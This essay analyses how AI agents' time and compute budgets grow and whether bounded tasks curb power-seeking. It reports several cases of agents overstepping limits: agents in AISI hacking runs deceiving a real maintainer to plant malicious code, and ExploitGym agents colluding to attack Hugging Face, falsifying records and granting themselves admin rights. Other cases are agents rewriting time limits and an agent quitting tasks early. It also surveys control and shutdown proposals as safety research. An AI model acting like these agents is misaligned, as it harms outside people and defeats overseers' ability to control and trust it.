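A software project from May 2026 shows how far compute can grow when an operator chooses to spend it. The creator of Bun, a widely used set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, wanted to translate its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many of the memory errors that had been causing crashes. According to jarred's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), the work took 11 days and cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's published prices. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. Anthropic bought Bun in December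 2025 and he works there, so this is a company's account of its own product.

No agent had to keep track of the whole project. For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two others looked for faults, and a fourth applied the corrections. At the peak, four of these loops ran at once with 16 agents each, or about 64 agents in all. If all of them had run throughout, the total would have been almost 17,000 agent-hours.

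The agents wrote 690 million tokens and read about 78 billion, or about 113 for each one they wrote. The system had already processed and stored 72 billion of the tokens they read. A cap on written tokens alone would have covered less than 1% of the total.

By his estimate, the port cost about $55,000 for each year of engineering time it replaced. But he says the team would never have done the work by hand, because a year without fixing bugs or adding features wasn't acceptable. Realistically, they would have left the code as it was. Comparing the cost of agents with the cost of human labor therefore misses that cheap agents can lead to large budgets for projects nobody would otherwise have started.

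### How better models change the best budget

An operator can choose a budget with the formula from the certainty argument, (1/k) ln(kV/λ), where V is the project's value, λ is the hourly cost of computing, and k measures how quickly computing reduces the chance of failure. For example, a project might be worth $100,000 and computing might cost $1 an hour.

If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of success per hour, the first hour is worth ten cents and the operator should spend nothing. If a better model has about a 1% chance per hour, the best budget is 691 hours. At about 10% per hour, it falls to 92. So as models improve, the best budget for any one project rises from zero and then falls. Budgets keep growing only if operators keep moving on to harder projects. Anthropic says that more capable models finish the same work sooner, which shortens runs, but that users may give them more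 ambitious work, which lengthens them.

Cheaper computing only modestly increases the best time budget for each project. If the price falls from $1 to ten cents an hour, the best budget for the third model rises from 92 hours to 115, and the bill falls from $92 to about $11.50. But projects worth a tenth as much also become worth attempting, so falling prices increase the amount of computing mainly by increasing the number of projects.

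### The case that useful agents outgrow their bounds

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that competition favors systems that act over systems that only advise. In his terms, a tool might list routes for a driver to choose from, while an agent would drive. By Amdahl's law, if a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, speeding up the machine can at most double the system's speed. As the machine gets faster, the person accounts for a larger share of the delay, so removing them is worth more.

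Each round of the loop includes 66 minutes of work by the agents and a ten-minute human review. The table shows the gain from dropping the review as the agents get faster.

| Speed of the agents | Round with review | Round without review | Gain from dropping the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 76 minutes | 66 minutes | 1.15 times as fast |
| 10 times as fast | 16.6 minutes | 6.6 minutes | 2.5 times as fast |
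| 100 times as fast | 10.7 minutes | 0.7 minutes | 16 times as fast |

Gwern also thinks people may stop contributing to quality. In "advanced chess", where a person and a chess program play as a team, the person at first chose most of the moves. Later the person mostly picked among the program's suggestions, and by around 2007 human mistakes, including misplaced mouse clicks, increasingly decided games.

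His second argument is that an agent can do at least as well as a tool, because it can always choose only to give advice. He concedes that this assumes the agent has had enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. He applies the same reasoning to the system's internal workings, arguing that a network can do better if it chooses what to look at, what to learn from and how much computation to use. A system with the same computing budget for every problem will lose to one that can use less on easy problems and more on hard ones. An operator could allow this and still cap the total, but the cap would have to be high enough for the hardest problem.

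Gwern allows that laws and fears of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there". *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of If Anyone Builds It's companion material for a book on AI risk, says that AI companies are trying to make their systems more agentic because users want it.

Ngo extends the argument to chief executives. He sees no reason to keep one who can't improve on an AI system's strategic advice or on another system's execution of it. He expects narrow systems then to merge into one that makes the decisions and acts on them, perhaps with an unbounded goal such as maximizing shareholder value. According to *Comments on CAIS*, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

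### Drexler's case that competition stops short of this

In the 2019 report, Drexler replies that customers pay for results. They want a car driven, a patient cared for or a theorem proved, and no single service needs every ability. He therefore thinks military and economic competition create demand for better services but no extra demand for a single open-ended agent that directs itself. He attributes the wish to build such agents to scientific curiosity and long-standing ambition.

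Drexler argues only that customers don't need a self-improving agent of that kind. He still thinks people will probably build one, which he calls artificial general intelligence, unless someone actively prevents it.

He agrees with Gwern that people will hand over decisions that depend on speed, but not strategic ones, where he thinks quality matters more and the criteria are often ambiguous. He argues that as people hand over more important decisions, the risks increase while the benefits decline, eventually to almost nothing.

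If a board spends one day each quarter choosing a company's strategy, eliminating that day speeds up the company by only about 1%. Ngo's argument doesn't depend on speed, though. He says the human decision-maker adds nothing, in which case even a small saving would favor removing them. That is persuasive only if the AI system reliably pursues the owners' goals, since a person who adds no insight can still refuse a plan that serves somebody else.

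Gwern and Drexler also disagree less than the essay's title suggests, because Drexler's services include agents that act. If Gwern is right, operators have reason to remove the points where an agent must stop and ask, along with any limit that costs them more than it saves. His argument doesn't show that customers will prefer agents whose goals have no end point.

### What people have done so far

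The evidence on the limits themselves supports the critics. Agents can do longer tasks, the longest interactive runs nearly doubled within about three months before slipping back, and one project used 64 agents for 11 days. People also use agents more. In a later study of about 400,000 sessions, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users averaged 20 hours a week with it, and that the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025.

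People also supervise complex tasks less closely. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as tasks take more steps, which is similar to Gwern's point about delay.

The record so far is closer to Drexler's prediction about who chooses the goals. In the Bun project, a person decided that the translation was worth attempting, spent about three hours working out the rules with the model, tested the process on three files, and later decided when to merge the result. For most of the 11 days, he read the agents' outputs and had the loops changed when something went wrong. He had much less control over the details. The change added more than a million lines, and he relied on the reviewing agents and an existing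 test suite with over a million checks. He could do this because the tests defined a correct result, and few business strategies come with such a definition.

Some customers already seem to want agents with open-ended goals. One of the most autonomous groups of actions that Anthropic found was cryptocurrency trading for profit, which resembles the money-making agent that Drexler warned about. Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real, and it rated their average risk at only 2.2 out of 10. The data don't show how many customers want such agents, and all of these figures come from one company, which used its own model to classify the actions.

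### What holds budgets down

Cost is the most common limit on an agent's time and compute. The Bun project tried translating three files before paying for 1,448. Anthropic used Claude to infer why people had interrupted Claude Code, and in 17% of cases the inferred reason was that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. But cost control only keeps a budget in proportion to the value of the work, so a company that would gain $10 million from a project has little reason to stop at $165,000.

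The agents also faced physical limits. Some of Bun's tests write gigabytes to disk or start about 10,000 processes, so software outside the agents limited their memory and processing power. The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

Safety concerns also led OpenAI to pause internal use of a model designed to work by itself for very long periods, according to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026). The model had recently disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, an old problem in geometry. During limited internal use, it took unwanted actions that OpenAI had not anticipated in its tests.

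OpenAI then built new tests from those failures and trained the model to remember its instructions better over long runs, where earlier versions had remembered them less well than on short ones. It also added a monitor that examines a whole run, not just single actions, and can pause the run and alert the user. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the several weeks before the announcement.

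The measures OpenAI describes add conditions for stopping a run but don't shorten the runs, which OpenAI says can last days or even weeks. This suggests that a developer who finds a long-running model useful will look for ways to supervise it before giving up the long runs. The pause shows that safety concerns can interrupt the trend toward longer runs, at least inside a company that can see what its model is doing.

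### A week-long task still ends

A task that lasts a week is bounded in Drexler's sense if nothing after the week counts toward its goal. Lengthening the run from an hour to a week makes more means worth acquiring, as in the deadline model, but it doesn't give the system a reason to acquire anything that would be useful only after the week ends. The growth in run lengths therefore weakens the part of Drexler's case that relies on tasks being too short for power to be useful, but not his claim that a highly capable system can have a goal that ends.

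Bun's maintainers now run a continuous service made up of tasks that each end. Software feeds deliberately odd inputs to Bun around the clock and sends any failure to Claude, which proposes a repair. At the time of the report, this had led to about 15 proposed repairs. People review each one and can still reject it, and at that rate the review takes the team very little work.

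## What have AI agents done when given bounded tasks?

Some agents have stopped long before they reached their limits, and others have sought time, access or help that nobody granted them. The most serious overreaching was in July 2026, when agents taking two tests of hacking ability acted against real people and organizations. The tasks in both tests had an end, so they directly check Drexler's claim that a system with such a task has nothing to gain from power.

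### A time limit within the agent's reach

In 2024, researchers built the AI Scientist, a system that carries out machine learning research automatically. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that its agent, working under a time limit, tried to extend the limit. Under the deadline model, an agent would gain from doing this, because extra time takes seconds to get and helps before the task ends. The agent acted as if the limit were only an obstacle, rather than part of the task.

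A more innocent explanation is just as plausible. Programmers often raise the time limits on slow programs, and a model that learned from their code may have copied this routine fix. The reason matters little to the person who set the limit, because a limit that the agent can rewrite isn't a hard cap.

Dharna and colleagues collected 26 accounts of unexpected behavior, most of them from researchers who were working on something else. They mostly left out tests designed to provoke manipulation, which answers the objection that experimenters staged the behavior. But because they collected only surprising cases, the accounts don't show how often such behavior occurs.

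Some of the accounts involve no planning by the system. In 2002, Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm, which varies designs at random and keeps the best, to look for a circuit that produces a steady wave of 25,000 cycles a second. They withheld the capacitors that such a circuit normally needs and scored each design on two thousandths of a second of output, or about 50 cycles. One design earned a nearly perfect score by acting as a radio receiver and amplifying signals from nearby computers. Even this short scoring window left time to use a resource that was already in the room. The score did not include the penalties for using outside resources that Drexler asks for.

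In 2019, researchers trained agents to fight small battles in the computer game StarCraft II. The agents learned to leave the area where they had control, because the game's own program then took over and fought well. The researchers changed the game so that the program no longer took over. They could have subtracted points for the handover instead, but they chose something closer to a hard cap.

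### Agents that stop too soon

Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) describes the opposite problem in Devin, the company's programming agent. When Sonnet 4.5 believed it was near the end of its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, it took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished, even if it had plenty of room. It consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and its wrong estimates were very precise.

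The model behind Cognition's agent Devin left jobs unfinished when it believed it was close to its token limit. Instructions at the start of a conversation didn't prevent this, so Cognition had to repeat them at the end. Giving the model a million-token window but stopping it at 200,000 tokens worked better, and the model then worked normally. The 200,000-token cap still limited how much Devin could use, but whether it finished the job depended on what the model believed the cap to be.

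Sonnet 4.5 also wrote more notes for itself as its context window filled up, and sometimes used more tokens on summaries than on solving the problem. Cognition suspects that Anthropic trained the model to do this. The notes were meant to help with the task, but they left out important details, so Cognition kept its own memory system. They are a mild example of a model preparing for a later run, with no sign that it valued its own survival.

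These findings are encouraging for anyone who hopes that a limited agent will give up. But companies that sell agents treat stopping early as a defect and work to remove it. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026), a promotional article, Cognition's head of research calls Claude Fable 5 the first Claude model he would trust to leave running overnight.

Pressure to use the whole budget can also come from another agent. *Organon* (2026) describes a system in which one agent directs others as they search for better solutions to a problem. On a puzzle about packing circles, the workers gave themselves 20 seconds per attempt, although the scoring software allowed about 360. The directing agent noticed and gave them an explicit computing budget and a rule about timeouts. Four attempts then ran over the limit and another changed a part of the program that was meant to stay fixed, so the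 directing agent spelled out the rules and began checking each attempt against them. The workers seem to have misjudged the time limit both when they used too little and when they ran over, and nothing suggests that they tried to change it.

### AISI's 122 runs

*Incident Report* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise across seven models. In each run, an agent's only task was to solve a challenge on a simulated network, such as finding a protected piece of data. The agents worked inside isolated virtual machines, but AISI gave them open internet access so that they could download tools. It also switched off the filters that developers use to prevent misuse. The agents' instructions did not tell them to leave people outside the exercise alone.

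In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| The five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because someone was vigilant.

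The shares in the table are rough. Finding no such actions in 44 runs is consistent with a true rate of up to about 7%. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left messages and accounts on the internet that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions belong to one sustained effort by one agent, so the figure for Mythos 5 may overstate how often the model would start such an effort on its own. But the reused accounts show that an agent can leave behind access that later agents can use after its run ends, as the server-repairing agent did with its logins.

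The activity lasted from July 25 to 28, long enough to wait for a stranger to answer a message. On July 28, AISI's security monitoring noticed unusual traffic, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

AISI concluded that the agents were trying to solve the exercise and used deception as a means. It partly blames its own setup, because in a number of runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe wrongly that it couldn't solve the challenge within its scope. But in other runs, an agent used deception even though it had the instructions it needed.

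The agents stayed within bounds in 112 of the 122 runs and never broke out of their isolated machines, as Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* also notes. AISI can't yet say when the agents understood that their actions were real. An agent that has spent hours on a simulated network might reasonably mistake a real website for part of the simulation. If so, it misjudged where its task ended, which would be easier to correct than a willingness to deceive strangers, though the maintainer would face the same malicious code either way.

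Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that two testing organizations, including AISI, disclosed on the same day that Anthropic and OpenAI models had tried to compromise outside systems in July, sometimes successfully. But in AISI's exercise, all the agents had internet access and most didn't misuse it, so Dharna and colleagues go too far when they conclude that a system able to reach its goal by going outside its bounds will do so.

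### A test that led to an attack on Hugging Face

On July 7, 2026, OpenAI began a series of runs of ExploitGym, a test in which an agent gets a program with a security flaw and has to use that flaw to obtain a hidden code. The instructions prohibited getting the code any other way. An agent could only pass or fail, so its goal was bounded, and submitting an answer ended its run. Each agent had a budget, in some cases enough to last for days. Network controls were meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another.

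*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is based on six days at OpenAI, where the three researchers examined about 1,300 transcripts and the messages agents had sent. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They found that about 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate and had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13. About 700 of these agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and gained access to private databases and code.

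Wijk and colleagues had an AI agent sort the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. About 60% mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored, while about 30% mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. This suggests that stealing answers was not the main motive, but nobody checked the sorting closely, and the two motives are hard to tell apart.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden codes without using the flaws. They cared about scoring because they mistakenly believed that a scorer would also read their transcripts and reject codes obtained that way. OpenAI used no such check, so they could have passed by submitting what they had. Almost everything they did afterward was an attempt to become surer of passing. Bostrom's paperclip maker similarly recounts its 32 paperclips.

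Unlike the paperclip maker, many of these agents expected to fail, so they could hope to gain almost the task's full value. OpenAI's technical report on the incident supports this explanation. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

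One agent planned to interfere with the scoring, but it was more than 90% sure that its answer was already right. It estimated that interfering would help in fewer than 5% of cases and had perhaps a 20% chance of ruining its task, so it dropped the plan minutes before submitting.

### Working for other agents' scores

Many of these agents acted to affect what happened after their runs ended, though a bounded task should give them no reason to. Some volunteered for experiments that could make them fail their own tasks, or ended their runs early, so that the others could learn about the scoring. One wrote in its reasoning that it wouldn't see the results after it exited but that helping would be altruistic.

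Agents recruiting these volunteers looked for ones with little budget left, which had the least to lose. That matches the deadline model, in which an agent loses less from an interruption as its deadline approaches. But under that model an agent has no reason to volunteer, since doing so doesn't raise its own score. One agent with a very large budget left agreed to sacrifice its run after others pressed it, reasoning that its prospects might already be near zero.

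The individual budgets did little to limit the group. An agent with a limited budget passed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer then assigned work to hundreds of other agents and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. The agents formed a chain of bounded runs like the ones Dai and Shah discussed, except that no operator had connected them.

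This behavior may have come partly from human writing, since the agents talked of peers and teams and adopted rules for vetoes, much as people on a shared project do. Training is a better-documented source. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool. In earlier training runs, it found rare cases in which agents had improvised other ways to communicate when the tool was off and had been rewarded for it. In one run that contributed to the main model in the attack, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed about the same, but the more serious kind rose sharply.

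An earlier episode also suggests that the model's habit of leaving messages came from training. Agents had been leaving one another messages before the July 7 runs, but OpenAI moved to a fresh system on July 6, and the move erased the messages. By the evening of July 8, agents in the new runs were communicating again.

### Shortcuts that training rewarded

OpenAI also saw an agent expand its own access during training. Its task was to publish a post that showed a particular time, but the interface had no way to set the time. The agent searched its environment, gave itself administrator rights and changed the time, and it was rewarded for the result. This kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs for the main model.

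The agent sought administrator rights because they helped it finish its bounded task and its reward did not depend on how it did so. Nobody had to train it to want those rights. Drexler's penalty for side effects would have discouraged this behavior only if the developers had noticed it. OpenAI says that the scale of its training makes it difficult to ensure that every problem can be solved as intended.

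CyberScoop quotes OpenAI describing the main model in the attack as "trained to be highly persistent and diligent in its work". This research model, which OpenAI never meant to release, accounted for about 95% of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol made up the rest. The persistence that led these agents to exceed their intended scope is close to the trait Sonnet 4.5 lacked, a readiness to keep working when the end seems near.

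OpenAI gave agents different amounts of reasoning, in some cases far more than its customers can use. It found that the longer it let a model work, the more likely the model was to probe its surroundings and eventually join the others. This is some of the best evidence that a tight budget at run time reduces power-seeking, but it doesn't show how. Longer runs may give a model time to form worse plans, or only more time to come across the messages.

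### Refusing, stopping and asking for help

The agents generally knew they were out of bounds. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents often said so in their reasoning, but that these concerns rarely changed what they did. One agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another decided against shutting down Hugging Face's machines but kept using the access it had. A third vetoed another agent's proposal to email a researcher about getting access to data, and the other agent complied.

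Only three to six agents in the transcripts considered telling a human, and none did. Some thought it wasn't their job, and some saw no easy way. Avilla's research agent, by contrast, stopped at its cap and got a larger one from its operator. An agent that believed its ExploitGym task was impossible had no comparable way to get the task changed, so it asked other agents. Agents also tried to falsify records of their own actions, mainly to mislead the scorer they imagined.

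### How unusual was it?

OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier, caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their goals. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, and even if there were only 20,000, at most about 6% of them joined the message board. But more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack took part in it.

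In tests after the incident, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran them with the software and standing instructions its customers get. These are the company's own preliminary experiments, but they suggest that much of the behavior depends on the setup, as Drexler would expect. A hundredfold reduction could still leave many cases across a large number of runs. If models compromised infrastructure in one test run in 50, the reduced rate would be one in 5,000, or 200 in every million runs.

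The independent account also has weaknesses. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of computing to have GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, read transcripts that no human team could have read in the time. They found errors in its analysis and worried that it was too charitable to the agents or exaggerated how impressive their cooperation was. They did not investigate how the behavior arose in training, so OpenAI is the only source on that question.

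Early on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including those coordinating the attack. Wijk and colleagues think something outside the agents shut them down before their budgets ran out. The attack had largely subsided by the time Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13. Later agents still found the same message board and adopted a method the first group had devised for proving who had written a message.

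## What kind of limit would remove the incentive to widen it?

Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had a bounded task and a budget, and they still reached past both. For a limit to leave an agent no reason to do that, it has to meet four conditions:

- Nothing after the end counts. The agent with one hour to maximize a company's profits fails this condition.
- Every resource has a price, or the cap is part of the goal. If only the operator's bill counts, a stranger's server is free.
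- The limit and later runs are out of reach. The system can't raise its own budget, start copies that nobody counts, or leave behind a login for tomorrow's run.
- Training obeys the same limits. Developers who compare versions of an agent over a month can select habits that a one-hour cap at run time won't remove.

Keeping the limit out of reach is also a precaution, since designers can't easily tell whether a trained agent has the goal they intended.

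An end date does little without the other conditions. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) discuss a shutdown timer, which makes an agent prefer to stop after a set time. They think a timer would help, but that there may be no duration both long enough for the agent to be capable and short enough for it to be safe. The deadline model gives some support to this worry, since a six-minute task leaves enough time to start copies of a program.

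Even an agent that meets all four conditions has a reason to stop people from switching it off halfway through its task. Several formal proposals would change what an agent has to gain, and each deals with a different part of the problem.

### An agent in a closed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent running on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. Pressing the button that opens the door ends the episode before the door moves, and the agent gets no reward for the remaining steps. There is also a time limit. The agent chooses its actions to maximize its reward in the current episode only.

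The AI can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can't leave until the rewards are final. Taking over a power grid therefore wouldn't raise its score, however capable it was.

But the agent has to learn how its world works, and it could get this slightly wrong. It might conclude that its reward is whatever number the computer has stored, rather than the number the operator typed. It could then try to trick the operator into starting something outside that later changes the stored number. If nobody has ever tampered with the computer's memory, both ideas predict the same rewards, so the agent can't learn from experience which is right.

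Cohen and colleagues deal with this by making the agent favor hypotheses that need little memory to simulate an episode. Each extra unit of memory multiplies a hypothesis's initial weight by a number β between 0 and 1. A hypothesis that needs ten extra units starts with about a thousandth of the weight if β is 0.5, and a ten-billionth if β is 0.1. The correct hypothesis can treat the outside world as frozen until the door opens, while the tampering hypothesis needs memory to track the outside world during the episode.

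They prove that as β approaches 0, the probability approaches 1 that the agent eventually settles on hypotheses in which its actions can't affect its current rewards through the outside world. They also prove that it eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, who chooses its actions in some episodes. The agent relies on the mentor less and less.

These results need strong assumptions. The true description of the world has to be among the hypotheses the agent considers, and accurate but dangerous hypotheses must always take more memory than the truth. The room can't leak information, and nobody can have tampered with the computer. The evidence for the memory assumption is thin. It comes from a public leaderboard of simulated tasks, where memory use rose with the size of the environment among agents that scored above the median. The safety theorem doesn't cover the agent's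 early behavior. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the agent would learn that rewards stop when the door opens, and that it would learn this long before it knew enough to make elaborate plans outside.

Nobody can run this agent, because it has to consider an enormous number of possible worlds. Cohen and colleagues call it "wildly intractable" but hope its design will carry over to practical systems. The ideal agent plans afresh in each episode, so it has no habits from training. A practical version would probably be a trained network, and its developers would have to make sure that training obeyed the same limits.

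The room also makes the agent much less useful. An agent in it can advise on a server repair but can't log in and do it. Its reward depends on convincing the operator, so a wrong answer that sounds right scores as well as a correct one. Cohen and colleagues suggest that operators could use the next episode to ask for the best argument against the previous answer.

The paper also considers blackmail, in which the agent threatens damage outside unless it gets a high reward. According to the paper, the operator can defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving. That works for threats, but people consult such an agent because they want to act on its advice. The agent gains nothing by either including a harmful step in a plan or leaving one out, so Wei Dai's worry about the cancer planner still applies.

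### Choosing at random from the best 1%

A quantilizer keeps its goal but limits how far its behavior can depart from behavior people already trust. Jessica Taylor proposed it while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes her work. The quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution, such as the plans a person might choose for a task and how likely they are to choose each. It ranks the plans by expected value and picks at random from the top fraction q, which is the best 1% if q is 0.01.

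This makes any plan at most 1/q times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution. If D(a) is the trusted probability of plan a and Q(a) is the quantilizer's, then

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Suppose each plan also causes some amount of harm that the goal leaves out, and that this amount is never negative. Then the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution, or 100 times at q = 0.01.

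For example, suppose one trusted plan in a million breaks into another company's server and causes $1 million of damage, while the rest do no harm. Picking a trusted plan at random has an expected cost of $1 per task. The quantilizer has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing the break-in on each task, so its expected cost is at most $100. An agent that always took the highest-scoring plan would break in every time if the free computing made that plan score highest, costing $1 million each time. The quantilizer is still risky if people use it often, because the chance of at least one break-in over 10,000 tasks could be as high as 63%.

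The bound is useful only if harmful plans are much rarer than q. In AISI's exercise, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 21% of its runs. If its ordinary behavior were used as the trusted distribution, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could choose such actions every time without violating the bound.

Taylor also found that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. One difficulty is that the factor multiplies with each choice. If an agent chooses from the top 1% at each of three steps, a particular sequence of steps can become a million times as likely as before. If the agent instead chooses once among complete plans, the factor stays at 100, but the agent can't revise its plan when something unexpected happens.

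Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, tested the idea on three simulated tasks, using between 380 and 3,835 human demonstrations for each. Each task had a flawed score. On the hopping task, the score rewarded a robot for leaning forward, and an agent trained to maximize it leaned forward and fell over. By the designer's real standard, quantilizers did better than the maximizing agents on all three tasks, but imitating the demonstrations worked somewhat better than quantilizing on two of them. On the hopping task, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat imitation.

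Carey also proves that the guarantee fails if plans can have unlimited hidden benefits as well as hidden costs. The trusted distribution might then look harmless on average only because a few very beneficial plans offset the harmful ones, and the top 1% might contain the harmful plans without the beneficial ones.

A language model could supply the trusted distribution. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes a simple version that samples several outputs and returns the best. With 100 samples, no output becomes more than 100 times as likely as it is in a single sample, but each answer takes about 100 times as much computing. A single sample is no more capable than a random good person. According to the essay, this makes it very unlikely to take over the world and also very unlikely to solve problems in quantum chemistry.

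This doesn't settle how to train a model to behave like a quantilizer when it acts over many steps, which a researcher at the research organization Forethought has called an open problem. That researcher prefers a related approach, proposed in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs*, of training AI systems to value each extra dollar or unit of computing less than the one before. Such a system would take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. Paying it to cooperate would be easier than getting it to gamble on taking control, though it would still value extra resources.

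### Agents that don't care how long they run

The philosopher Elliott Thornley's proposal concerns shutdown, which the four conditions do not fully cover. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) lists the assumptions behind his earlier result on why agents resist shutdown. They include that the agent has transitive preferences and that it cares only about the results of tampering with an off switch, not about the tampering itself. Under these assumptions, an agent that thinks it can do more good by staying on will tend to favor preventing shutdown.

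*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) states that theorems like this also assume complete preferences: for any two outcomes, the agent either prefers one or values them exactly equally. Thornley drops this assumption. His agent has preferences between runs of the same length but none between runs of different lengths. A person can similarly have no preference between becoming a doctor and becoming a musician, even if choosing music came with a $100 bonus.

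In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent ignores how likely each run length is. It adds up how well it would do at each possible length and chooses the action with the highest total.

Suppose an eight-hour agent produces one unit of work an hour, and there is a 50% chance that someone will switch it off after five hours. It could spend ten minutes reducing that chance to 1%. An ordinary agent would do this, because its expected output would rise from 6.5 units to about 7.8. Thornley's agent instead adds its output in the two cases without weighting them by probability. It gets 5 plus 8, or 13, if it does nothing, and 4.83 plus 7.83, or about 12.67, if it spends the ten minutes, so it leaves the switch alone.

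By the same arithmetic, the agent could still want more computing power. If it spent the first hour acquiring a tenfold speedup, it would produce 40 units in a five-hour run and 70 in an eight-hour run, or 110 in total. An agent that is indifferent to run length therefore gains nothing by resisting shutdown, but it can still gain by seizing servers. It also wouldn't spend any time repairing a broken off switch.

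To train agents this way, Thornley and his co-authors have an agent repeat the same small task many times without remembering its earlier attempts. They multiply its reward in attempt i by

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k)

where λ is a number between 0 and 1, a is how many times the agent has already chosen a run of this length, and k is the number of lengths available. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the short one in its first two attempts. A third short run has its reward multiplied by 0.9, and a long run by about 1.11. Since the agent can't remember what it chose before, it does best to choose each length half the time, then do as well as possible within that length.

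The task is to collect coins on a small grid, where pressing a button delays shutdown. Thornley and colleagues found that simple agents learned the intended behavior and needed few extra attempts to learn to collect coins. Cullen and colleagues then trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 new ones. They measured "neutrality", which is 1 if the agent is equally likely to choose either of two lengths and 0 if it always chooses the same one. The networks scored 0.75 and 0.77. A steady 79–21 split would score about 0.75. The networks also collected more of the coins available for their chosen length than ordinary agents did, perhaps because acting randomly reduced overfitting.

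*Towards Shutdownable Agents* also reports training two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which read a description of a grid and chose one of five courses of action. The paper reports a neutrality of 0.96 and a perfect score for collecting coins. This shows that the training works on language models, but a multiple-choice question about coins is very different from a long task with real tools. Cullen and colleagues call experiments in larger and more realistic environments a priority.

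The coin score also doesn't show how many coins an agent gives up by choosing a shorter run, because it counts only the coins available in the run length the agent chose. If the short run offers 2 coins and the long run 4, an agent with a perfect score on both measures collects 3 on average instead of 4. Thornley argues that this loss should be smaller in the real world, where an agent can rarely choose exactly how long it will run and would instead work well at every length it might get.

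### Penalizing every large effect

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give an agent the objective

U = u − μR

where u is the value of its task, R measures its impact on the world, and μ sets how heavily the impact counts. This has the same form as Drexler's charge for side effects. They also put a ceiling on u, so that an agent can't make up for a huge impact by doing a huge amount of the task.

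To measure impact, the agent compares the world with one in which it was never switched on. It predicts a very large number of unrelated facts in both worlds, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. If it plans to take over the world, its predictions should differ for many of these facts, even though nobody explicitly forbade a takeover. Seizing another company's servers might have too small an effect to show up, unless some of the facts were about those servers.

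Choosing μ is hard. Designers could start with a value so high that the agent does nothing and lower it until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the agent might go straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous, with no safe value in between. If news that an AI system had acted at all would change public policy, any useful action would count as a large impact.

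Armstrong and Levinstein suggest not penalizing the impact people want. For example, the penalty could ignore the contents of the agent's message to its operator, but then nothing would make the message safe. In another example, two agents each work out one coordinate for aiming a laser at an asteroid. Each assumes the other is switched off, in which case the laser will miss and its own answer will have little effect. Together they deflect the asteroid. This is ingenious, but it also shows that agents with a low impact individually can have a large impact together. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that this could happen by accident and suggest making the agents indifferent to one another, which they call a patch.

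They ran no experiments, and calculating their penalty would require predictions about millions or billions of facts. Later work hasn't made the idea easy to apply. Naiff and Goel (2023) reviewed the proposals in *Low-impact agency* and called a formal definition of low impact "elusive".

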